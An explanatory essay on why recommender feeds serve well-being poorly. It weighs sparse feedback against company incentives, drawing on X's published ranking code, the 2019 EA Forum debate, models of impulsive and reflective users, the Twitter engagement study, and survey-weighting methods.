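# Why recommender systems serve well-being poorly: sparse feedback or company incentives

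## What do recommender systems learn from, and what is the dispute about?

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items (posts, videos, films, news stories) for each user from a large collection. Facebook's news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix all use one. Unlike a search engine, which responds to a query, a recommender mostly predicts what someone wants from what that person and similar people did before. It learns from clicks and viewing time because people rarely say directly whether something was worth seeing.

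Critics argue that feeds built this way serve well-being poorly. Well-being here means how a person says their life is going, on reflection, rather than what they like or use in the moment. Some critics think nobody knows how to learn well-being from such sparse evidence, while others think companies could do better but choose not to because a better feed would reduce use and revenue.

### From millions of videos to a screenful

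If a user opens a video app with ten million clips, running a large model over every clip would take far too long, so the system narrows the selection in stages. The social network X has published the code for its feed, which makes the stages easy to follow. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the release to 20 January 2026.

Retrieval comes first. As X (2026) describes it, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. It also adds recent posts from accounts the user follows, then filters out duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and anything from a blocked account.

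For each remaining candidate post, a ranking model predicts the probability that the user will take each action on a list. X's list has fifteen actions, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post, but no survey answers. A ranking formula then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting. The user sees the posts with the highest sums. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned, AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, the system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35. It selects more than it shows because late checks remove some posts.

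For the video app, suppose the formula has three terms:

score = 1 × P(finishes the clip) + 5 × P(comments) + w × P(would call it worth the time)

The last probability is a prediction of how the user would answer a survey question. Now rank two clips, with invented numbers.

| Clip | P(finishes) | P(comments) | P(worth the time) | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry rant about a politician | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
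| Lesson on fixing a bicycle brake | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

The rant ranks first when w is 1, entirely because of the comments it will attract, but the brake lesson ranks first when w is 3. The order flips at w = 1.5 without any change in the clips or the user.

Weights multiply the predicted probabilities of actions, not counts of actions that have already happened. When Twitter (now X) published its formula in 2023, readers worked out that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets, figures that CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* repeats from Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. Replies are much rarer than likes, so a reply needs a large weight for its small probability to affect the score much. The ratio therefore shows how much the score rises with a small increase in each probability, not that Twitter valued one reply as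 highly as 27 retweets.

Real formulas are also much longer than three terms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a core of weighted predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. The paper came out of a day-long workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, and it is the best public account of how companies use non-engagement signals. Many of its claims rest on what unnamed platforms reported at the workshop, so outsiders cannot check them.

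### What there is to learn from

Engagement is what a user does with an item, such as clicking, watching, liking, commenting or sharing. It is by far the most plentiful signal. Every clip on the screen produces some, since even when a user scrolls past, the system records how long they paused.

Retention is whether users come back, which companies measure by daily or monthly active users or by sessions. The company has this figure for every user too, but can't tie it to a particular item. If someone watches eighty clips on Monday and returns on Tuesday, the company can't tell from the log which clip, if any, brought them back. This makes it a hard statistical problem to find the weights that would maximise retention, and Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed way of solving it. Experiments can test only a few combinations of weights, because each combination needs many users and a long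 run. Estimates from ordinary logs are more precise, but they mix up the effect of the feed with differences between the people using it.

Quality scores rate how informative, toxic or spam-like an item is, regardless of who views it. A lesson on bicycle brakes gets the same score whether or not the viewer owns a bicycle. Paid raters supply some of these scores, and a classifier trained on their labels can then score every item, so quality scores are also abundant.

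Surveys come closer to measuring well-being. An item-level survey asks about something the user has just seen, for instance whether it was worth their time. Platforms ask a small, usually random, fraction of users about a small fraction of items. Random sampling helps because a minority of heavy users produces most of the engagement, and a random sample is less skewed towards them. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used these surveys and trained a model on the few answers to predict everyone else's. User-level surveys ask about a person's experience or life as a whole. Meta's long-running survey asked people whether they had encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation, among other things, in the previous seven days. Such answers are the closest measure of well-being, but like retention, they don't show which items were responsible.

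User controls are settings and buttons that let people steer their feed, such as "see less like this", muting a word or blocking an account. Although these controls are always available, most platforms at the workshop reported that fewer than 10% of people use any besides the follow button. An internal Facebook analysis from 2022 found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

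So the signals that exist for every user and every item are either records of behaviour or scores that are the same whoever is watching. Considered judgements are scarce or aren't tied to a particular item, which is what people mean by sparse feedback.

### Four things a company can maximise

"Facebook maximises engagement" can mean at least four things, and much of the confusion about motives comes from switching between these meanings. Telling them apart requires two kinds of experiment. In an A/B test, a company shows one version of its feed to a randomly chosen group and another version to a second group, then compares what the groups do. A holdout is a randomly chosen group that the company keeps on an older version for months or years to measure the long-run effect of everything it has changed since.

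Researchers usually report effects on survey answers in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary across people. An effect of 0.05 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

Cunningham and colleagues arrange a company's objectives in four levels, renamed here in slightly plainer terms. An impression is one showing of one item to one user.

| Level | What the company does with the metric | Typical metrics |
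|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Sets targets for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of impressions that break the rules |
| Holdout goal | Judges a team over 6 to 12 months against users who did not get its changes | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality |
| Launch decision | Decides, usually after an A/B test of one or two weeks, whether to release a change | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
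| Ranking formula | Orders the items for each user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A change can fail at one level and succeed at another. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone and began to rank by clicks and watch time together. By the company's own account, clicks fell at first and retention rose in the long run. Anyone who looked only at clicks during a two-week launch test would have seen a failure, but the change served the company's goal of continued use, which was the same before and after.

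This is why critics and companies so often argue about different things. A critic finds predicted comments and shares in the ranking formula and concludes that the company cares only about engagement. The company answers that its goals concern long-term value to users. It may be describing its goals accurately even though the formula contains those predictions. Including predicted survey answers in the formula doesn't prove the company right, however. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, so a firm that cared only about its number of daily users could have good reason to include one.

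Publishing a formula, as X has done, discloses only the bottom row of the table. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by an expert group on recommender design, calls for platforms to disclose the weights, their measures of long-term user value, and the internal metrics by which they judge their product teams. Those team metrics would reveal more about motive than any list of weights, because they determine which changes engineers are rewarded for.

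### Two explanations, and a doubt about both

We call lost well-being a capability limit if no one can tell which recommendations would serve it, and an incentive limit if the company can tell but prefers something else.

In the example with the two clips, a capability limit would be a problem with the predictions. The model might put the brake lesson's chance of a good survey answer at 0.20 when the truth is 0.40, or "worth the time" might be a poor measure of how anyone's life goes. An incentive limit would be a problem with the choice of w. The predictions would be sound, but the company would keep the weight at 1 because the rant brings more comments and visits. Telling which limit applies takes evidence from outside the formula, because a company that distrusts its survey predictions also has good reason to keep w low.

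A third view is that nobody has shown that feeds do people much harm, so there may be little for either sparse feedback or company incentives to explain.

### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

All three positions appear in one comment thread, under *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, which Vendrov and Nixon posted in May 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people debate how to do the most good. They urged readers to work on bringing recommenders into line with what users value, by which they meant above all what users would want with more information and more time to think. Much of their case was about AI, since they expected lessons from recommenders to carry over to the control of far more capable systems. But they also estimated the direct loss to users. Facebook, YouTube and Netflix together took up about 2.4 billion hours of people's time a day, or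 100 million person-years each year. If a better feed made that time 1% better, the present loss would be a million years of healthy life annually. They assumed the 1% and allowed that the total could be a hundred times too high or too low.

Vendrov and Nixon's most useful step was to ask why companies had not already built such feeds if they were profitable. Either well-aligned recommenders have little commercial value, or they are very difficult and expensive to build, or the solution is a public good, which benefits every firm but which no single firm has enough reason to pay for. Vendrov and Nixon chose a mixture of the last two. In their model, companies would invest heavily once somebody had proved the idea practical and profitable, much as Google did in image recognition after outside researchers made the breakthrough. A small field of 10 to 30 people working for three to five years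 might bring that moment three years closer. They put the chance that their model was wrong in a way that invalidated the analysis at about 30%.

William S, a commenter who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, thought this overstated how much the problem was one of research. Fully understanding a person's values may need new science, but existing methods could already train the classifier needed for a switch that turns off inflammatory political news. If Facebook offered no such switch, the reason might be that advertising rewards keeping people on the site as long as possible, or that users had no rival with the same content to move to. In that case, the remedy might be a new organisation that builds better recommenders with current knowledge.

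Vendrov replied that a lack of research was still the bigger obstacle. He guessed that around 99% of users would never touch the switch, partly from laziness and partly because they would not trust it, since it might hide an important story or something a close friend had shared. The feature would therefore not change any metric the company tracked, so no engineer or product manager would have a reason to build it. He believed that most companies would start to optimise for value to users if they had a robust and well-tested measure of it, even if doing so reduced short-term growth somewhat. As evidence, he cited Twitter's call for research on how to measure the health of conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news.

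Vendrov was right that few people use such settings, as the workshop's figures show, but the rest of his reply is weaker. Inviting research commits a company to very little. His explanation for the missing switch is also partly about incentives in launch decisions, since the company rewards staff for improving certain metrics and this feature improves none of them. Low use also depends on what the company sets as the default. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2021 internal Meta document, taken from a court case, about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn the option on themselves, 0.72% did, but 35% left it on when Meta made it the default. A company that wanted people to have calmer political news could make that the default and let them opt out.

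An engineer on Netflix's recommender, who posts as TedSanders, questioned how anyone could measure whether a recommender is aligned with its users. He was certain that people prefer Netflix's suggestions to a random draw from the catalogue, and he considered the system aligned in that basic sense, but he did not know what further progress would look like. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows, and few of them rate anything. He asked whether, if Netflix served what people said they wanted and more of them cancelled, it should conclude that they had not wanted Netflix. He added that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, not hours viewed, so in theory its interests differ from its customers' only where the customers' spending doesn't serve their own interests.

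This is the capability limit in practice, and a better business model does not remove it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about subscription services, which need to keep their customers while current designs struggle with long-term outcomes of any kind. Sanders's test, a comparison with random videos, is easy to pass, though. Another commenter in the thread had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the commenter wanted, and the test would not detect that problem.

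Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, challenged the post's opening claims that recommenders damage relationships, reduce people's capacity to think and radicalise their politics. He followed the four links behind those claims and found two news articles, a study of what people believed about Facebook's algorithm, and a paper on phones whose findings might be explained just as well by email. He was not convinced either way about whether recommenders caused a major problem. He argued that without a definite problem to fix, nobody could know whether a given change would help or hurt. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to the post conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was weak and speculative.

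Vendrov did not think the concession defeated the argument. He thought some changes, such as ranking by what users would endorse on looking back, would probably do good even if present feeds do no particular harm. The distinction is fair, because both limits concern how a feed compares with a better one that might have replaced it, and a harmless feed can still be much worse than that. Shah replied that attempts to build the better feed could go wrong. If a company trains a model on thousands of considered judgements, as many as it can afford, the model may still give high scores to terrible material unlike anything in its training data. The people who supplied the judgements may not resemble the other users, so those who came for mindless fun may find the feed useless. Or people may judge badly when they reflect, reject everything frivolous, and then stop using the product because it has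 become dull.

Later evidence has narrowed Shah's doubt but not removed it. Stray and colleagues called the findings on adolescent well-being and on polarization mixed. The consensus at the workshop of platform staff and academics was that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that platforms have no effect, because experiments on individual users miss the way publishers adapt to the ranking, and a 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of the users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), however, describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky, before and after the 2024 US election, in which an engagement-based feed amplified toxic and moralised posts and left users believing that politics was more polarized. Perceived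 polarization doesn't directly measure well-being, but the experiment compared ranking algorithms, which none of the four links in the 2019 post did.

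## Why do clicks and watch time not show what is good for people?

Clicks and watch time record what people did. They show what is good for people only if people mostly choose what they would endorse on reflection. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. This inference is unreliable when people act against their own considered judgement, because someone who is glad to be watching and someone who meant to stop half an hour ago can produce the same clicks and watch time.

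Statisticians say that data fail to identify a quantity when no amount of that kind of data would determine it. A company can ease sparse feedback by collecting more of it, but if clicks don't identify well-being, more clicks won't help the company determine it. The problem also spreads between users, because recommenders predict a person's tastes from people with similar histories. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, warn that "behavioral similarity is not welfare similarity". Two people who visit the same places may weigh the enjoyment against the trip quite differently.

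### One session, two decision-makers

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that wants only to make its users happy but sees only how long they stay. Since the company's incentives are good by assumption, anything that goes wrong in the model comes from its limited ability to tell what makes users happy. The paper compares the company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

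Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and count only the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants. The user sees items one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

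The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, after which further items are worth nothing to it. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing. The paper calls p the moreishness of the content and q its span.

A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Adding them up gives

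average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user has a fair idea of what a visit is worth, and stays away altogether if the second figure is negative.

Now take two invented users, Ana and Ben, with v = 4 and W = 1.

| User | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Value of a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
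| Ana | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Both watch six items on average, but Ana gets seven times as much out of it. In this model, swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so a company couldn't tell the two apart by session length even if it logged a million sessions from each.

### When longer use is better, and when it is worse

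Suppose the company changes Ana's feed and her sessions get longer. If the new content holds her considered interest for longer, so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, her average session grows from 6 items to 11 and its value to her rises from 14 to 29. If the new content is only harder to put down, p rises instead:

| p (with q = 0.8) | Session length | Value of a session |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
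| 0.8 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0 (Ana stays away) | 0 |

A company that tested only session length would approve both better content and content that is harder to put down. If it kept raising p, Ana's sessions would grow steadily longer until she suddenly quit. Her longest sessions come just before that, at p = 0.9375, when she watches 20 items and gains nothing on balance. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises session length leaves the user with a value of zero. They connect this result to heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts.

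But gripping content can also be better content. If v rises with p, from 4 when p is 0 towards 4.8 as p approaches 1, Ana's value first rises from 15 to a peak of 16 at p = 0.5, then falls. A company that removed all gripping content would make her slightly worse off.

Engagement can also be misleading when people aren't acting on impulse. Suppose each video takes up time that a person values at 1. A single clip that shows how to fix a brake might be worth 11 to them, for a net benefit of 10. A ten-part series on the same repair, worth 1.5 a part, has a net benefit of only 5 but produces ten times the viewing. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a company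 that maximises engagement does nearly as well for its users as it could.

The model shows how a well-meaning company can go wrong, but not how many real users are like Ben. It also simplifies a great deal. It draws items at random from a fixed mix, and it leaves out habits by assuming that a user's tastes don't change with use.

### What would separate Ana from Ben

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra evidence, and most of them need far less data than ranking does.

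Surveys are the most direct way to learn whether longer sessions leave people better off, and a company may have enough answers for this even if it has too few to rank items by them. Ana's sessions are worth more to her the longer they last. Ben's are worth most to him at three or four items, and sessions of eleven or more leave him worse off than not opening the app. The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. Ana would say about five items and Ben about two, though they both watched six. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making it a goal to minimise unwanted use, however, because someone who never visits has none.

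The number of visits helps too. On a busy day, when W doubles to 2, a visit is worth 8 to Ana and −4 to Ben, so Ben stays away. If a change makes sessions longer but fewer people visit, the company has probably made its feed more moreish. Behavioural data can therefore help show what is good for people, but only if it records the right behaviour and is interpreted using some theory of why people do it.

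Design changes can serve as experiments. Suggesting a break gives users a chance to reflect and leave. Ana will usually carry on, since she still wants most of what she watches, while Ben will often go. Autoplay makes it easier to keep watching without reflecting. If it raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that these conclusions depend on prior assumptions about how breaks and autoplay affect people, which the designer can't get from the data.

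A large company could do all of this. Most of the platforms at the 2024 workshop already ran item-level surveys, and all of them can count visits. The identification problem explains well why a company that looks only at engagement will make mistakes, but it explains less well why a company would keep looking only at engagement.

### Inferring considered preferences from behaviour

Later researchers have tried to learn more from the data that platforms have in abundance. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, uses the times at which people come back. The idea is that a useful session gives people a reason to return for weeks, while a merely gripping one draws them back only for a short while.

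They model visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. Here each past session adds two terms to the user's current rate of return:

a₁b₁ × exp(−b₁s) + a₂b₂ × exp(−b₂s)

In this expression, s is the time since the session, a₁ measures how strongly its items appealed to impulse, and a₂ measures how useful they were to this user. The two effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂, and the model requires b₁ to be larger than b₂. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the return times are enough to recover both parts separately. The company can then recommend items that score well on usefulness.

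The method depends mainly on the assumption that the pull of compulsion fades quickly. A compulsion that lasts for months would enter the slow term and count as usefulness, and Agarwal and colleagues say that they leave out long-term addictive behaviour. They tested the method only on synthetic data, which can show that it works if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether they do.

Kleinberg and colleagues cite an experimental study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, *Digital Addiction* (2022), as evidence that people have self-control problems with social media and that habit formation may explain much of their overuse. They also cite it among the experiments in which people induced to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. If habit brings many people back, a feed tuned to increase return visits will reinforce the habit as well as serve the person. This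 is also a problem for companies that measure long-term value by retention.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) combines users' choices with their ratings. It gives each item an enrichment value u, which is what the user truly wants from it, and a temptation value t, which is its immediate pull. Choices and ratings both reflect the two values, but ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, since people usually think longer about a rating than about what to watch next.

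Suppose that enrichment gets a quarter of the weight in choices and three quarters in ratings, and that a film scores 7 on choice and 5 on rating:

0.25u + 0.75t = 7

0.75u + 0.25t = 5

The solution is u = 4 and t = 8, so the film is tempting but not very enriching. If ratings reflected enrichment alone, u would be 5. The estimate of u therefore depends on the weights, which the method also has to infer.

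Even once the values are known, ranking by enrichment alone can serve users worse than ranking by clicks. This happened in a simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items when the alternatives to the platform, such as online gambling, were more tempting and less enriching than its own content. Users ignored the enriching recommendations and gambled, whereas cat videos would have kept them on the platform. When the alternative was studying for an exam, the best policy was to recommend something dull enough to send the student back to work. To serve well-being, a platform therefore needs information about the rest of the user's day, and its logs contain very little of that.

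Anwar and colleagues also report that their method beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films each person was offered and turned down, so they had to simulate those choices. They also assumed that temptation had not influenced the ratings. The result shows that the calculation can run on real ratings, but it isn't evidence that people would be better off using the method.

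### What it costs a user to steer the algorithm

Users may be able to show the company what they want on reflection by what they refuse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who knows that an engagement-maximising algorithm is learning from her and tries to steer it. Her reflective self decides whether to start an item, and her impulsive self decides how long she stays with it. In one example, a person wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her.

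Suppose the singer's songs keep her listening for ten tracks and calm music keeps her for four. If she always accepts the singer, the algorithm will keep recommending the singer. To get calm music instead, she has to accept the singer less than 40% of the time, so that the singer's average falls below four tracks. Each time she refuses, she misses some music she would have enjoyed. If most similar listeners prefer the singer, the algorithm starts by predicting that she does too, and it takes more refusals to change that prediction.

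In that harder case, Shirali finds that refusing pays only for a user who looks far enough ahead. The number of future recommendations she takes into account has to exceed

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is the value she gets from each kind of music. With values of 10 and 8 the threshold is 5 recommendations. With values of 10 and 9 it is 10, because a smaller gain takes longer to repay the cost of refusing. A user who plans less far ahead does best, by her own short-sighted reckoning, to accept whatever comes, and she ends up with the feed that suits the algorithm.

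A button that lets her show disinterest with little effort makes this easier. With the first pair of values, and counting the effort of pressing the button as a loss of 0.2, the threshold drops from 5 recommendations to 3.5, because she can tell the algorithm about her tastes without giving up as much music.

Shirali assumes that users know what every item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly infers their strategy, so the real burden on users is probably greater than in the model. People who don't use the controls on real platforms may be content with their feeds. Another possible explanation, based on the model, is that they have found that steering takes more patience than the improvement is worth.

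### What engagement ranking selected on Twitter

The models assume a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured such a gap in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-work site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

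The comparison with a chronological feed matters because people choose whom to follow. Somebody's feed may be angry partly because they follow angry accounts, so only the difference between the two sets of tweets is due to the ranking.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
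| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when tweets are ranked by engagement than when they appear in chronological order. In this study, users wanted the tweets chosen by engagement ranking only slightly more than the chronological ones overall, and they wanted the political tweets it chose less. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what users wanted from the feed as a whole, but a bad one for political tweets. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which engagement can track value for some kinds of content but not others.

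These effects aren't comparable with the workshop's smaller figure of under 0.05 SD for broad measures such as well-being. Milli and colleagues asked about reactions to single tweets, and the standard deviations describe how those reactions vary. Participants didn't report how their lives were going. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated about twenty tweets in a row, which is not how people normally use Twitter.

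The researchers then built an alternative feed from each person's ratings of roughly twenty tweets. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. Readers felt happier with this feed than with Twitter's ranking, and its tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and were less partisan and hostile.

Most of that political improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their opponents, and so fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore reinforce their views more than engagement ranking does. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell considerably and readers didn't see more tweets from their own side. The study had only about twenty tweets per person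 to choose from, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform that could search millions might find civil tweets from opponents that people would be glad to read.

### How sleep reminders kept people up

A recommender learns continuously from what people do, so a wrong inference from their behaviour can change what they see next. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one such case on a large short-video platform. To reduce unhealthy late-night use, the company raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to bed. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users.

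During the campaign week, late-night use in that group was 14.75% higher than among users who didn't get the boost, and overall use was 2.18% higher. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the company switched the boost off.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the system's learning loop. Before the campaign, the system had underestimated how much some users would watch celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and collected almost no data that could have corrected the estimate. The boost put celebrity content in front of these users, and they watched it. Their responses went into the system's training data, and after the campaign it gave more weight to related content. The strongest evidence for this explanation is that the effect persisted when the reminders were no longer boosted. The platform's logs show that the feed had changed, though habit alone might also have kept people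 on the app.

The reminders also differed from the breaks that Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind. A break works because it is dull, which gives the reflective self a chance to decide. A video of a film star may well keep the impulsive self in charge, whatever the star says.

Luo and colleagues describe the outcome partly as a correction, in which the system discovered hidden demand and matched content to users better. Their measurements don't establish this. They observed that people watched more, which one would expect whether the new videos were better or only harder to stop watching. The company initially thought some of this viewing was bad for people, but its recommender had no way to represent that view, so it counted every extra minute at 3 a.m. as a success. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting it, and the staff who planned the campaign evidently wanted the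 opposite.

### Are considered answers any more reliable?

Much of this argument treats what people say on reflection as a better guide than what they do, but people also misreport what they want. Some describe the viewer they would like to be, and others give whatever answer sounds respectable. The Netflix subscribers TedSanders described, who asked for uplifting documentaries and then watched reality crime shows, may have been doing either.

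Anwar and colleagues describe how one of them joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. They also cite a study by Milkman and colleagues of the rental service Quickflix, which found a gap between the films people put in their queues and the order in which they watched them. A company that ranked films by what people say they want to watch would recommend many films they never start.

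But the same author did eventually watch *Lawrence of Arabia*, on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. The author had really wanted to see it but chose easier alternatives on ordinary evenings. Queuing a film is also a prediction about what one will want later, whereas an item-level survey comes after the viewing, which leaves less room for wishful thinking.

The Twitter audit gives some evidence on whether people answer in ways that make them look respectable. People who wanted to make a good impression would probably have asked to hear from both sides and objected to insults. Instead, selecting tweets based on their answers removed many of their opponents' tweets and left attacks on those opponents about as common as before. The answers were therefore probably fairly sincere, but not especially high-minded. This suggests that a company can learn what its users think by asking them,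 but that following their considered preferences may not be good for politics.

The objection still partly applies to the methods for recovering preferences. Anwar and colleagues' model accounts for ratings biased by temptation, but not by vanity. If people give five stars to films they admired but did not enjoy, the method will count their admiration as enrichment.

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. One can question that choice, since an hour of silly clips may be a good way to spend an evening. But their reflective self can enjoy silly clips too, and is worse off only when the person keeps watching after it has had enough. Someone who also wants to count the impulsive self's pleasure still needs to know how much of each session was impulse, which session length doesn't show.

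## How much can be learned from the few people who answer surveys?

A company can ask users for their considered judgement, but researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute knew of no platform that does so after every item. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. That gives less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

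At those rates, someone who watches a hundred videos a day sees a questionnaire every other day and answers about one every hundred days. It takes roughly a hundred answers to estimate the share of videos a person likes to within ten percentage points, and this viewer would need 27 years to give that many. But a platform with a billion views a day would collect close to 100,000 answers daily. Companies can therefore learn a lot from direct answers about what viewers like on average, but almost nothing about any one viewer.

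Feedback is sparse partly by the company's choice. Kuaishou could ask about more than 0.5% of views, but Li and colleagues say that questionnaires interrupt people. The low response rate is harder to change. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) gives an average response rate of 0.75% for online surveys, compared with 4.4% for surveys sent by post.

### How a survey model works

A survey model learns from the few survey answers a company has and predicts how every other user would answer about each item. The video app from the earlier example could use one to predict which clips people would call worth their time.

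The platform first picks views at random and asks users about them. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey at Meta that could follow any recommended video, including one the user had skipped. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video. These users have seen enough to judge it, but someone who leaves after two seconds because the video is bad is never asked. The model has to estimate how users would rate such videos from answers about the ones people kept watching.

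The app then asks a single question, since a longer survey would discourage people from answering, and gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond.

Survey answers are too few to train a large model on millions of users and clips, but the company already has a large model that predicts likes, comments and viewing time. A small model can take those predictions as inputs and learn only how to combine them to predict survey answers, which requires thousands of answers rather than billions. It might learn, for instance, that people tend to regret clips with many predicted comments and little predicted viewing time.

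This shortcut limits what the model can learn. Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers shared little information with any single engagement signal, and they concluded that surveys capture something behaviour doesn't. If that is right, a model that relies mostly on predictions of people's behaviour will miss much of what the surveys were meant to add. Combining many signals with details of the video can recover only part of what is missed.

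Finally, the app adds the prediction to its ranking formula. With predicted chances of 0.20 for the political rant and 0.40 for the brake lesson, the lesson came out ahead once the survey weight w passed 1.5. A weaker model's predictions would be closer to the average. If the average clip has a 0.30 chance and the model predicts 0.28 for the rant and 0.32 for the lesson, the lesson doesn't come out ahead until w passes 7.5. So a company could give its survey predictions substantial weight and still show much the same feed as before.

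### Correcting for people who don't answer

Suppose the app surveys 500 heavy users and 500 light users. Of the heavy users, 20% answer, and 80% of those are pleased. Of the light users, 4% answer, and 40% of those are pleased.

| Group | Asked | Answers | Pleased answers | Weight per answer | Estimated number pleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 500 | 100 | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Light users | 500 | 20 | 8 | 25 | 200 |

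If every answer counts equally, 88 of the 120 people who answered are pleased, or 73%. But each heavy user who answers stands for 5 heavy users, and each light user who answers stands for 25 light users. With those weights, the estimate is 600 pleased out of 1,000, or 60%. The raw figure was too high because the people who answered were mostly heavy users, who like the app more.

Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, because each answer's weight is one divided by the probability of getting it. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues applied it to recommender surveys at Google in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020). They reported that ranking with the corrected predictions raised user satisfaction in live A/B tests. Real systems use many more than two groups. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated each person's chance of answering from age,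 region, activity and time on the platform.

The correction makes the estimate noisier, raising the margin of error from about 8 percentage points to about 11. If one light user changes their answer, the corrected rate moves by 2.5 points, compared with 0.5 for a heavy user. Companies often limit this noise by trimming the largest weights, which brings back some of the bias.

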